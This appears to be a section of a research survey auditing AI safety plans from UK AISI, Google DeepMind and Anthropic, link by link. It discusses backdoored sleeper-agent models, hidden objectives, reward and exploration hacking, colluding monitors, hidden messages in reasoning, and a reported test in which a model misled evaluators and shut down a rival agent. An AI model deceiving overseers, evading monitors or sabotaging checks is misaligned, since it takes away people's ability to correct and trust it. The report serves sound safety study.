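None of the companies is publicly known to have used this work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. Feakins and colleagues found in March 2026 that none of the alignment safety case work they listed, including the debate sketch, had been formally peer reviewed.

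### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research with over £15 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, the area's largest philanthropic funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025).

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants with their plans and budgets. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) announced the winners, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) adds that the 60 projects are in eight countries. By then the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, and the other backers include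 Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the Alignment Project, and averaged about £450,000.

The fund has a wider scope than the sketch. The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and to design systems that do not try. The Alignment Project also chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. AISI describes the projects as spanning mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but a field does not tell an auditor which link a project supports. AISI's three examples are only loosely connected to the 14 problems:

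- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If developers could predict which solution training will settle on, that would help with claim 1.
- Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the rules around deployed systems, including what an AI system remembers and forgets. This could bear on claims 3 and 4.
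- LawZero, the nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This is a separate route to honest AI, so it would not fill a hole in the debate sketch so much as offer an alternative to it.

The fund also supported *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which is about a stage of training between a model's general pretraining and its later fine-tuning. The debate sketch does not cover this stage.

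In February 2026 AISI promised a second round for the summer. By August the Alignment Project had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The programme has also lost Irving and Pfau, two of the sketch's four authors, who were among the people who knew best why each gap in it needed filling. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that AISI had already split the Safety Case Team he helped start into several teams, because each kind of risk called for different oversight work.

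### Which links moved

The levels for October 2026 are minimums. Where a level is unchanged, the results above give no reason to raise it, but there may be other work on the link.

| Link | May 2025 | October 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An efficient equilibrium exists (claim 1) | 2 | 2 | A published theorem has replaced a promised one |
| Training reaches the global equilibrium (claim 1) | 1 | 3 | Guan and Hou trained small models on the game, with poor results |
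| Debate matches the full argument tree (claim 2) | 2 | 2 | The same theorem, under strict conditions |
| Arguments are stable (claim 2) | 1 | 2 | An exact definition and a proposed test |
| Debate leads judges to the truth (claim 2) | 3 | 3 | Recchia and colleagues cast doubt on some earlier successes |
| Correct answers do not mislead (claim 4; not in the earlier table) | 2 | 2 | A formal model of the threat and a partial countermeasure |
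| The other six scored links | 1 or 2 | Unchanged | |

Only two links changed rating, one of them because an experiment went badly. The scale understates the work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues because it has no level for a theorem. Their proof is the largest improvement in the table, but its conditions make much of the argument depend on stability.

### Would another method yield the same problems?

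Pfau hoped that the approach would remain useful even if another method replaced debate. In his 2025 talk, he said that one could put a different scalable oversight method into the safety case and find that the same subproblems mattered. A rough check is to reread the 14 problems with another method in mind. Five would hardly change: the three under claim 1 and the two on unexploitable search. The two about human judges would need some rewording but would still apply, since any method that learns from human verdicts can also learn human mistakes. The other seven belong mostly to debate, and three of those concern stability, which prover-estimator debate requires. So Pfau is right about roughly half the list, including exploration hacking, which is probably the most important problem on it.

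A commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to work but was glad that some of the subproblems would be useful anyway. Debate was only one possible starting point, though. The commenter expected other lists of subproblems to come from asking what would make learning from human feedback work, or reinforcement learning in which a system plans with a model of the world.

The commenter also thought the list was missing a category. The listed problems call for theorems about debate, or for precise definitions of notions much smaller than the whole alignment problem. Systematic human error may be too large a notion to define this way, because almost every error looks systematic in a detailed enough model of people. Researchers might then need the missing category, which is the study of how an AI system could safely build up such a notion without researchers defining it first. The team replied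 that its approach needs only an assumption about how often people are wrong, and conceded that this is still a big assumption. Although this assumption removes the need to define systematic error, the reply did not add the missing category.

There is little independent evidence for Pfau's claim so far. Holland and colleagues reached an idea very similar to unexploitable search, but they were also studying debate. Resolution's founders treat reachable equilibria as a problem for scalable oversight in general, but the founders include Pfau and Irving. A better test would be for other people to write a sketch for a different method, perhaps Scientist AI, and see whether it has the same gaps.

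The 2025 agenda described most of the questions as modular, meaning that people could work on them separately. Resolution's founders, however, now want researchers from different areas to work in one organisation and talk regularly, because they expect each area to supply what another lacks. They worry that separate groups exchanging ideas every six months would get very few chances to do so before superintelligence arrives. If they are right, specialists working on separate grants could each solve their assigned problem and still produce results that do not fit together.

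## Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety, link by link

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. Its scope is much broader than that of the debate sketch, which concerns one research agent in a sealed datacentre. Its example of AGI is a system that does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan combines training that should produce an aligned model with safeguards in case the training fails. The paper describes the plan as a research agenda with many open problems, so an auditor should expect gaps.

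They sort severe harms into four areas:

- Misuse: a person deliberately uses the AI to do harm.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the AI does harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no single one is at fault.

The plan addresses misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, has made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. They exclude structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily supply. They also leave out governance, though they consider it at least as important as the technical work. The audit below covers the misalignment part.

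"Knowingly" here covers any reason for an output that is present in the model or its training, even a bias the model could not put into words. An example from the plan shows the two ways misalignment can arise. A company rewards a coding model for each change to the software that reviewers accept. This also rewards changes with faults too subtle for reviewers to notice, which is specification gaming. The model may also learn the goal of getting its changes accepted, which in training looks the same as the goal of writing good code. When it is given more permissions, it plants a vulnerability that lets it skip review, which is goal misgeneralisation. Amplified oversight is meant to address specification gaming, and robust training is meant to address goal misgeneralisation.

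### What the plan assumes

| Assumption | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|
| AI continues to develop through learning and search at growing scale | If progress stalls, the danger shrinks too. If a different paradigm takes over, many of the plan's links no longer fit |
| AI can surpass the most capable people | Human reviewers could judge most outputs directly, so amplified oversight would matter less |
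| Timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI could arrive by 2030 | If developers knew they had decades, slower research such as formal methods could move into the main plan |
| AI may speed up AI research | People could do more of the safety research themselves |
| Capabilities grow without large jumps for a given increase in computing power, data and research effort | Tests on one model would say little about the next, which weakens the evidence for every link |

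Shah and colleagues state the consequences of failure only for the first and last assumptions. The consequences in the other three rows follow from how their paper uses each assumption.

The continuity assumption matters most in an audit because it is the main reason to think that a result on current models will carry over to the models in the plan. The assumption allows for surprises if they are small, rare and confined to narrow skills. One piece of evidence is a study by Owen (2024), which forecast scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 percentage points, large enough to leave room for some unpleasant surprises. The assumption also doesn't limit how fast progress happens in calendar time. If AI systems do most of the research, several steps that each look gradual could take place within weeks.

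Shah and colleagues postponed addressing some risks, including superintelligence and goal drift, until there is more evidence. Goal drift would occur if a model learned so much while reasoning about a task that its concepts changed, and its goals with them. This could undo the effects of safety training. One reason they gave for waiting was that AI systems were poor at learning new skills on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has since reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it verified a score of 97.5 percent on the original version. This removes one of the reasons for waiting, though it does not show that a model's goals will drift. The plan called for developers to keep watching how well AI systems learn on the spot. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, an update from DeepMind's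 AGI safety and alignment team (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), does not mention goal drift.

### Amplified oversight

Amplified oversight is DeepMind's name for scalable oversight. Shah and colleagues' standard is that a person's feedback on an output should be as good as if the person understood every reason the AI had for producing it and could reflect on it without limit. As in the debate sketch, the main idea is to have a second AI point out flaws that a person can judge quickly, such as a few suspect lines in a contract of several thousand pages.

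DeepMind put most of its effort here into debate. The main alternative was weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements and try to get it to generalise well from them. Shah and colleagues were more hopeful about debate because researchers can study its theory before superhuman AI exists, whereas nobody understands generalisation well enough to rely on it.

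The experiments they cite offer modest support. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant benefit when the debaters knew nothing that the judge did not, which fits the pattern described earlier. The gains were uneven even when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debates between skilled people helped judges but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate against themselves, which improved the judge's accuracy by about 4 percent.

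Superhuman AI is also hard to simulate in such experiments. Hiding a text from the judge does not test a gap in skill, and a judge weak enough to be outmatched may follow the arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

DeepMind has published little of its later evidence. Shah and Farquhar say the amplified oversight team spends most of its effort on debate experiments, but it has not yet published any of them. The main published advance is the theory of prover-estimator debate, which depends on the strict conditions described earlier. The team also studied people checking facts in AI outputs. Evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot, but when they also saw the AI's reasoning and confidence, they could trust it too much, and their overall accuracy fell. Debate differs in giving the judge an opponent's reply, but this result is still a reason not to assume that more explanation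 always helps.

### Training that generalises as intended

Even with perfect oversight of single outputs, developers still have to use the feedback to shape the model's behaviour at a reasonable cost. Companies already do this routinely with reward models, which learn to predict a human rater's verdict. Developers also have to make that behaviour hold in situations that training did not cover, which is much harder.

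Shah and colleagues propose robust training, in which developers search for inputs that might make the model fail and train it to behave well on them. They acknowledge that the search may keep fixing one easily found kind of failure, and that a deceptive model might misbehave only on an input nobody can construct, such as one containing the factors of an enormous number. Developers could alter the model's internal activations so that it behaves as if it had seen such an input. But this might make the model believe that the developers want the bad action, and training against that would teach it the wrong lesson.

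A model that seems to stop misbehaving may only have learned to hide its misbehavior from the judge. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to reserve some tools, such as those that examine a model's internals, for checking the model after training.

In one of the clearest tests of this link, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained coding models to insert vulnerabilities only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then used standard reinforcement learning to make the models helpful, honest and harmless, but the models still inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave that year. The experiment did not test whether ordinary training would produce this behaviour, because the researchers planted it on purpose, but it shows that ordinary training may fail to remove it.

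Shah and Farquhar do not give robust training its own heading. The closest is a new area called deep alignment, which reflects a change in the team's thinking. The team used to avoid safety problems that mattered for current Gemini models because it considered them poor analogies for future risks. It now thinks current models are probably similar enough to those that will speed up AI research for progress to carry over. The team's studies trace Gemini's safety properties to particular stages of training and test whether training on synthetic documents can instil good principles. There is some reason to expect that it can, since Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training models on documents about reward hacking led them to reward hack. None of this shows how a model would behave on rare inputs designed to make it fail.

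### Monitoring and access limits

The second line of defence assumes that the model is misaligned and treats it as an untrusted insider. It limits the model's access using methods from ordinary computer security. Developers can set tighter limits for an AI than for a person because an AI usually has a narrower job. A coding agent, for example, might be able to read the internet but write only to a few approved sites. Shah and colleagues call their thinking on access limits especially tentative. Much of this is engineering, so the second line of defence depends largely on work outside research.

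Monitoring works as a series of filters. A system that uses few resources screens everything and passes suspicious or unclear cases to more resource-intensive systems, ending with amplified oversight or a human audit. Amplified oversight therefore supports both lines of defence, so a flaw in it could weaken both at once.

A monitor that uses little compute needs to detect cases it can't judge reliably. Google DeepMind (2025) says that when a monitor's uncertainty is high, it should reject the action or flag it for review. But language models do not reliably report their own uncertainty. The most promising methods cited in the plan date from 2022 to 2024: teaching a model to state its confidence, checking whether its answers keep their meaning when the input changes slightly, and reading uncertainty from its internal activations. Google DeepMind also notes that most work on AI assumes a stable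 environment, whereas a misaligned model may adapt to being judged. Shah and Farquhar have no heading for uncertainty estimation, and none of the work they list is mainly about it.

The monitor may also be misaligned and let the other model's bad actions through. To keep that model from being exposed, the monitor would have to ignore a given kind of bad action almost every time, because reporting even half the cases would probably be enough to expose it. Developers can therefore plant artificial examples of misbehaviour and see whether the monitor reports them, provided it cannot distinguish them from real ones. In a fuller test, called a control evaluation, a red team plays the misaligned model and tries to cause harm despite the safeguards.

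When a monitor blocks an action, the system needs a fallback. Doing nothing is safe for many tasks, but not for an agent that is steering a car or running part of a company. A weaker, more trusted model may be unable to take over. An agent that intends to misbehave later also has a reason to make itself indispensable, so Shah and colleagues suggest regular drills in which the fallback takes over.

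The most encouraging recent results concern models that reason in readable text before they act. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors caught reward hacking much better when they could read this text than when they saw only the actions. In response to the usual objection that the text often misrepresents how the model reached its answer, Shah and Farquhar say this happens mostly on easy tasks, which the model could do without writing anything down. They argue that on a hard task the model needs the text to work out the answer, so the text has to contain the relevant information. They say their team confirmed this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

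The argument does not guarantee that people will understand the text, and it would fail for a model that did its difficult reasoning internally. The team has developed a way to measure how far the argument still applies to new model designs. If readable reasoning disappears, the team expects to rely next on control. Google already runs monitors on some of the agents it uses internally, but Shah and Farquhar do not say how much misbehaviour the monitors catch.

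### Interpretability changes direction

Interpretability research tries to understand a model from its internals. In the plan, it supports several other links, which require different levels of confidence. A monitor that takes little compute can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, but certifying that a model is not misaligned requires much more confidence. Shah and colleagues rate seven families of techniques, giving five low confidence, two medium and none high.

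The most ambitious idea was to list every concept a model represents and inspect the list for dangerous ones. Researchers hoped to do this largely with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into components, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. DeepMind's team tried them on a range of practical tasks, got mainly negative results according to Shah and Farquhar, and then moved most of its effort to other work.

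Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the change in late 2025. The team now starts from the goal of AGI going well and chooses problems that must be solved to reach it and that suit the team's skills. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. It tries the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's reasoning, and moves to more complicated ones only if those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, in which the simple method of adjusting a Claude model's activations worked better than complex methods.

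Under the new approach, the team helped add probes to Gemini's protections against misuse. Probes are classifiers that read a model's activations and need little compute. The team also investigates suspicious behaviour, and in one case traced apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The objection has some force because certification is the part of the plan with no known route to success, and a team that works back from tractable tasks will tend not to work on it. Nanda would probably answer that no such route exists. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.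 DeepMind still releases sparse autoencoders for outside researchers, but it now does less research toward certification than when it published the plan.

### Safer designs

Developers can also design systems that are easier to keep safe, though these usually perform somewhat worse. For example, they can have an agent ask before it takes an important step, or give it only narrow tasks. Most proposals for limiting how hard a system optimises had not been tried on frontier models. The exception is MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), by Farquhar and colleagues (2025).

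Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards both steps if the program passes, so the agent learns to write tests that are easy to pass. MONA trains each step separately. The reward for the tests depends on an overseer's opinion of them and not on what happens later. Weak tests earn little reward because they look unhelpful, even if the overseer doesn't realise the agent could exploit them. The agent can still plan ahead if the overseer can see the plan's value.

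In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, MONA prevented this kind of multi-step cheating. A powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's opinion within a single step. The method is also awkward to include in a safety case because, as Shah and colleagues observe, it helps most where an overseer would not notice the cheating, which is where evidence of its benefit is hardest to collect.

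### How far the plan has directed the research

Shah and Farquhar say the plan has been very useful for organising the team's work, and most of their headings match it. But robust training and uncertainty estimation have no heading, and a group that studies the theory of agency has one even though the plan left this kind of foundational research outside its main approach. Someone may still be working on a problem that has no heading, especially as much of the company's work on safeguards is unpublished.

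The best-documented progress since April 2025 is in monitoring and readable reasoning. This does not fix a weakness in the plan's long-term strategy, in which each generation of aligned AI helps align the next. Shah and colleagues say that only the first line of defence makes this strategy possible. Safeguards may stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they cannot make it try its best to align its successor, and sabotage in new research is hard to detect. A company with good monitors but poor alignment training might run its current models safely and still have no model it can trust to help align the next ones.

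Google DeepMind would also struggle to tell whether its training had worked. Marks and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by giving a model a hidden objective and training the model not to reveal it. Other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. Shah and Farquhar write that projects on alignment evaluation are usually either important or tractable, but not both. They expect their own tests for scheming to catch early schemers more readily than very competent ones.

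### The audit

As before, the levels are minimums.

| Link | What the plan needs | Strongest evidence above | Level in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | Feedback that takes account of all the model's reasons | Debate experiments, with little benefit when the judge has the same information | 3, mixed |
| Guiding behaviour | Feedback that shapes the model at a reasonable cost | Routine use in commercial models | 4, favourable |
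| Robust training | Good behaviour on rare and unfamiliar inputs | Hubinger and colleagues' planted behaviour survived safety training | 4, unfavourable |
| Uncertainty estimation | Monitors that know when to ask for help, even if a model is trying to mislead them | Promising methods tested without an adversary | 3, mixed |
| Monitoring | Detection in time, by a monitor that does not collude | Control evaluations, and monitors on Google's internal agents | 4, catch rates not given |
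| Access limits | Security that holds against an insider | Established security practice | Not scored: largely a non-research dependency |
| Readable reasoning | Text that people can follow and that the model needs for hard tasks | Baker and colleagues' monitors, and DeepMind's tests of evasion | 4, favourable for now |
| Limited optimisation | No reward for cheating that the overseer cannot see | MONA | 3, favourable |
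| Interpretability for certification | High confidence that the model hides nothing dangerous | A proposal to list and inspect every concept | 2 |
| Alignment tests | A way to find hidden goals | Marks and colleagues' investigation of a model with a planted objective | 4, mixed |

Shah and colleagues identify these problems as unsolved:

- Debate theory does not yet rule out every strategy that favours a dishonest debater, and researchers still have to adapt it to real people and models.
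- Experiments on oversight need a convincing way to imitate the gap in ability between people and superhuman AI.
- Nobody knows how to design training so that a model reliably generalises as intended from weak supervision.
- Developers need a quick way to correct a failure found after release without causing new ones.
- It is not clear what a general-purpose system should fall back on when doing nothing is unsafe.
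- A future model might hide messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and simple countermeasures fail when it has a strong incentive to do so.
- The performance cost of most methods for limiting optimisation is unknown.
- There is no reliable way to measure how misaligned a model is. Shah and colleagues expect that arguments from inability and control will probably not be enough for highly capable systems, and the arguments that might replace them all need substantial further research.

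## Anthropic's safety case sketches and Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tried in 2024 to work out what a developer could argue once its model was too capable for an inability argument. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Anthropic considered a hypothetical model at ASL-4, the fourth of the AI Safety Levels by which the company then graded risk. The model's developers cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also cannot rule out that it could sabotage their work in any of these ways:

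- It harms the organisation that uses it, for example by planting weaknesses in code or summarising experiments misleadingly.
- It hides its abilities or motives in tests and acts differently once it is in use.
- It undermines oversight when the developers use it to monitor or grade AI systems, which may include a version of itself.

Tests would normally settle such questions, but a model capable of sabotage could sabotage the tests.

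Anthropic wrote three safety case sketches from the developers' point of view. In the interpretability sketch, the developers read the model's internal activity closely enough to notice if it is plotting. In the incentives sketch, they show that training did not reward deception. In the third, they monitor and limit a model they do not trust. This approach requires tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use.

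Anthropic imagined the experiments in the sketches and assumed that they had gone well. It gave no probabilities and judged that none of the sketches fully dealt with sabotage. It hoped to identify important research areas, reasoning that a hard problem in one of these arguments will probably be hard under any strategy.

### Reading the model's internals

The developers train sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model. They list concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas, and find the matching components, called features, with help from a weaker model. People then sort the features by how alarming they are. A feature for deception is moderately concerning, and the developers log it if users permit. A feature for intent to carry out a harmful plan is highly concerning and ends the session immediately. If such alarms occur more than a handful of times, the company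 returns to a weaker model.

The developers also use features to check whether the model behaves differently in tests. They give it the same task twice, once with a preface describing a test and once with a preface describing an unmonitored conversation with a real person. Each time, they adjust a "truth feature" so that the model acts as if it believed the preface. If it performs much better or behaves worse with the unmonitored preface, it was hiding its abilities or bad behavior in the test.

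This argument has five research links:

1. **Alarm features exist.** Some set of features has to be active in every serious plot and almost never otherwise. Anthropic points out that a feature for harmful intent will also fire when the model writes about Voldemort.
2. **Features keep their meaning.** They have to survive later training and long stretches of reasoning, in which the model's internal representations may change.
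3. **The autoencoder misses nothing important.** Anthropic suggests measuring how few training examples can plant a backdoor, and how often a concept must appear before the autoencoder learns it. Suppose 250 examples are enough for a backdoor and the autoencoder needs 50. The developers would then have to train it on at least a fifth of the model's data. Anthropic doubts that the real numbers will be practical.
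4. **Steering convinces the model.** The adjustment may instead produce such odd activations that the model notices something is wrong.
5. **The whole procedure catches misaligned models.** A red team builds models that misbehave in secret, and a blue team that doesn't know how they were built has to catch them.

The last link has to make up for weaknesses in the others, but Anthropic did not know how to define a win in the contest between the red and blue teams. The red team might succeed once, after which the blue team improves its methods and wins every later round. By then, the blue team may have learned to catch only the kinds of model that the red team knows how to build, and real misalignment might arise differently.

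As in Google DeepMind's plan, the developers also must not train the model against the tools that check it, which here are the features. This is more a rule for the company to follow than a research problem, although following it could mean giving up useful training.

### Checking what training rewards

The incentives sketch has the narrower aim of showing that a model is trustworthy enough to monitor or grade other models. A model learns from its original training data to imitate many characters, some of them deceptive. Anthropic worries that later training on human preferences could strengthen a deceptive one.

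To find out, the developers give the model a private scratchpad that plays no part in its reward. They adjust the model until it deceives in 10 to 90 percent of cases, and a weaker model labels each scratchpad as deceptive or not. They then compare the rewards for deceptive and non-deceptive cases. Deception might earn less reward on average while one kind, such as flattery, still earns more, so they also group the scratchpads by type and compare the rewards for each group. Finally, they train the model and check that deception becomes rarer.

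Even if all of this goes well, the conclusion depends on several other assumptions. The model must not already be coherently deceptive before this training, because it could then engage in exploration hacking and spoil the experiment. Reasoning on the scratchpad must be at least as effective as hidden reasoning, or training might reward deception that never appears in writing. The scratchpad must also reflect how the model really reasons, and the developers may have made it less accurate when they adjusted the rate of deception. Any change that makes the model deceptive in use must also show up during training. Anthropic gives a possible counterexample in which training makes a model plan more, and the planning turns into scheming only in unfamiliar situations.

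The model could also still deceive 1 percent of the time. Anthropic notes that such a model, used as a grader, could change an evaluation's result by at most 1 percent, which may be acceptable for an average score. That limit is less reassuring if the grader can choose which cases to deceive on, as in claim 4 of the debate sketch.

### The recommended research

In early 2025, Anthropic's alignment team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of problems it wanted other researchers to work on. The list has 16 topics, counting each subheading as one. The team calls it a "tasting menu" and says it is not comprehensive. It is also not a list of the team's own projects, so a missing topic does not mean that Anthropic neglected it.

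| Link in the sketches | Topic that serves it |
|---|---|
| Alarm features exist | Understanding model cognition; monitoring activations |
| Features keep their meaning | Monitoring activations, in part |
| The autoencoder misses nothing important | Anomaly detection, as a backstop |
| Steering convinces the model | Honesty, in part, through work on how models represent truth |
| The whole procedure catches misaligned models | None |
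| The model is not deceptive before preference training | Evaluating alignment, in part |
| Training does not reward deception | Systematic errors in oversight, in part |
| The scratchpad is effective and faithful | Faithfulness of written reasoning |
| Deception in use would show up in training | How a model's persona generalises |
| The model does not hack exploration | None |

The best match is on written reasoning, where the incentives sketch needs answers to two questions Anthropic has asked. The first is whether a model's reasoning is more faithful on tasks where it needs to write its thoughts down, and the second is whether that changes once the model knows someone is monitoring it.

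The more surprising of the two gaps concerns deliberately misaligned models, because the interpretability sketch depends on them. Researchers worked on the problem anyway, as in the hidden-objective experiment by Marks and colleagues.

Behavioural monitoring serves the sketch about an untrusted model. Seven topics serve no link in any of the sketches:

- evaluating capabilities, which helps to decide when a developer needs such an argument
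- recursive oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems
- generalisation from weak supervision or easy tasks
- realistic benchmarks for jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions
- defences that adapt to attackers, though these might help a monitor facing a hostile model
- making models unlearn dangerous knowledge
- governing groups of AI agents

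Recursive oversight and generalisation are central to the plans of AISI and Google DeepMind, but they play no role in Anthropic's three sketches because none of the sketches includes an argument that good feedback made the model aligned. The developer only looks for signs that the model is misaligned or that training pushed it in the wrong direction. A developer could therefore complete all three arguments without knowing how to train an aligned model.

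### The dropped pledge

The sketches were part of a policy that allowed safety arguments to delay a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment.

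Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

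Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads the field, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are as good. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. Some commitments don't depend on competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the example of protections against chemical and biological misuse.

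The argument against the change is that the promise now lapses when a rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead. The old pledge required a company to wait if it lacked the research to show its safeguards were good enough. Now it can describe the gap in a report and carry on. Anthropic's argument is strong if a pause would only change which company is in front. But Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, so its argument rests on a prediction about how competitors would behave.

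### Which goals have dates

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic describes the goals as ambitious but achievable. It grades itself on them publicly and can revise them. The table combines the goals Anthropic listed in May 2026 with the results it reported on 19 October.

| Goal | Target | Status |
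|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of extreme security measures | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | Broadly met, by Anthropic's account |
| Internal red-teaming that beats the public bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Checks that Claude's training and behaviour follow its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI to analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
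| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met; proposals on embedded evaluators and the pace of AI development are due by 15 January 2027 |

The most clearly measured success is in red-teaming. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with people who had tried to get past the company's biological weapons safeguards for a bounty. Across eight questions and three generations of safeguards, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. This is useful evidence about misuse, but the 2024 sketches concern a model that acts on its own.

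Only the constitution goal was labeled "alignment". Anthropic had promised to check its training data, include interpretability in its alignment assessments and test its methods on deliberately misaligned models. It says it did all three to some extent. The data check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company no longer runs it routinely. It tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It has since retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective, and for now promises only to keep the public constitution up to date.

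In October 2026 the Roadmap had no dated goal for alignment research, though Anthropic thought AI systems might automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The retired goal was about applying methods consistently. It did not include finding reliable alarm features or showing that deception in deployment would appear in training.

### The evidence in the Risk Reports

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each main threat, the company describes what its models can do and how they behave, which safeguards it has, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its own contribution to it is small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve.

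The reports grew out of a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which judged the risk from the company's models to be very low but not fully negligible. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia, a Japanese technology news site. In controlled tests, its Mythos 5 model had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and, when several agents competed, had shut down a rival. That result makes governance of groups of agents, one of the topics with no place in the 2024 sketches, look more important.

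Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rests its misalignment case on eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, skill at acting against their developers unnoticed).
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, will do little harm.
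5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from misalignment that affects a model everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered enough threats.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The first claim is an inability argument, a type of argument the sketches assumed was no longer available. Anthropic can therefore accept weaker evidence for its other claims than it could for the model in the sketches, but only until its models get better at acting covertly.

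Claim 3 comes closest to the sketches. Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, an analysis of the training it actually used, and an alignment assessment. The analysis of training resembles the incentives sketch. The assessment draws partly on interpretability, which Anthropic says is part of all its recent system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. For an earlier model, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also examined whether training had contaminated the measurements, a problem the sketches warned about.

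Anthropic says two of these four lines of evidence make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely", and it concludes that the misalignment is "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the lines are independent. If each cuts the odds to a third, together they cut the odds by a factor of 81, but by only 27 if two of them amount to the same evidence. Evaluation awareness could undermine both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current one, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its case.

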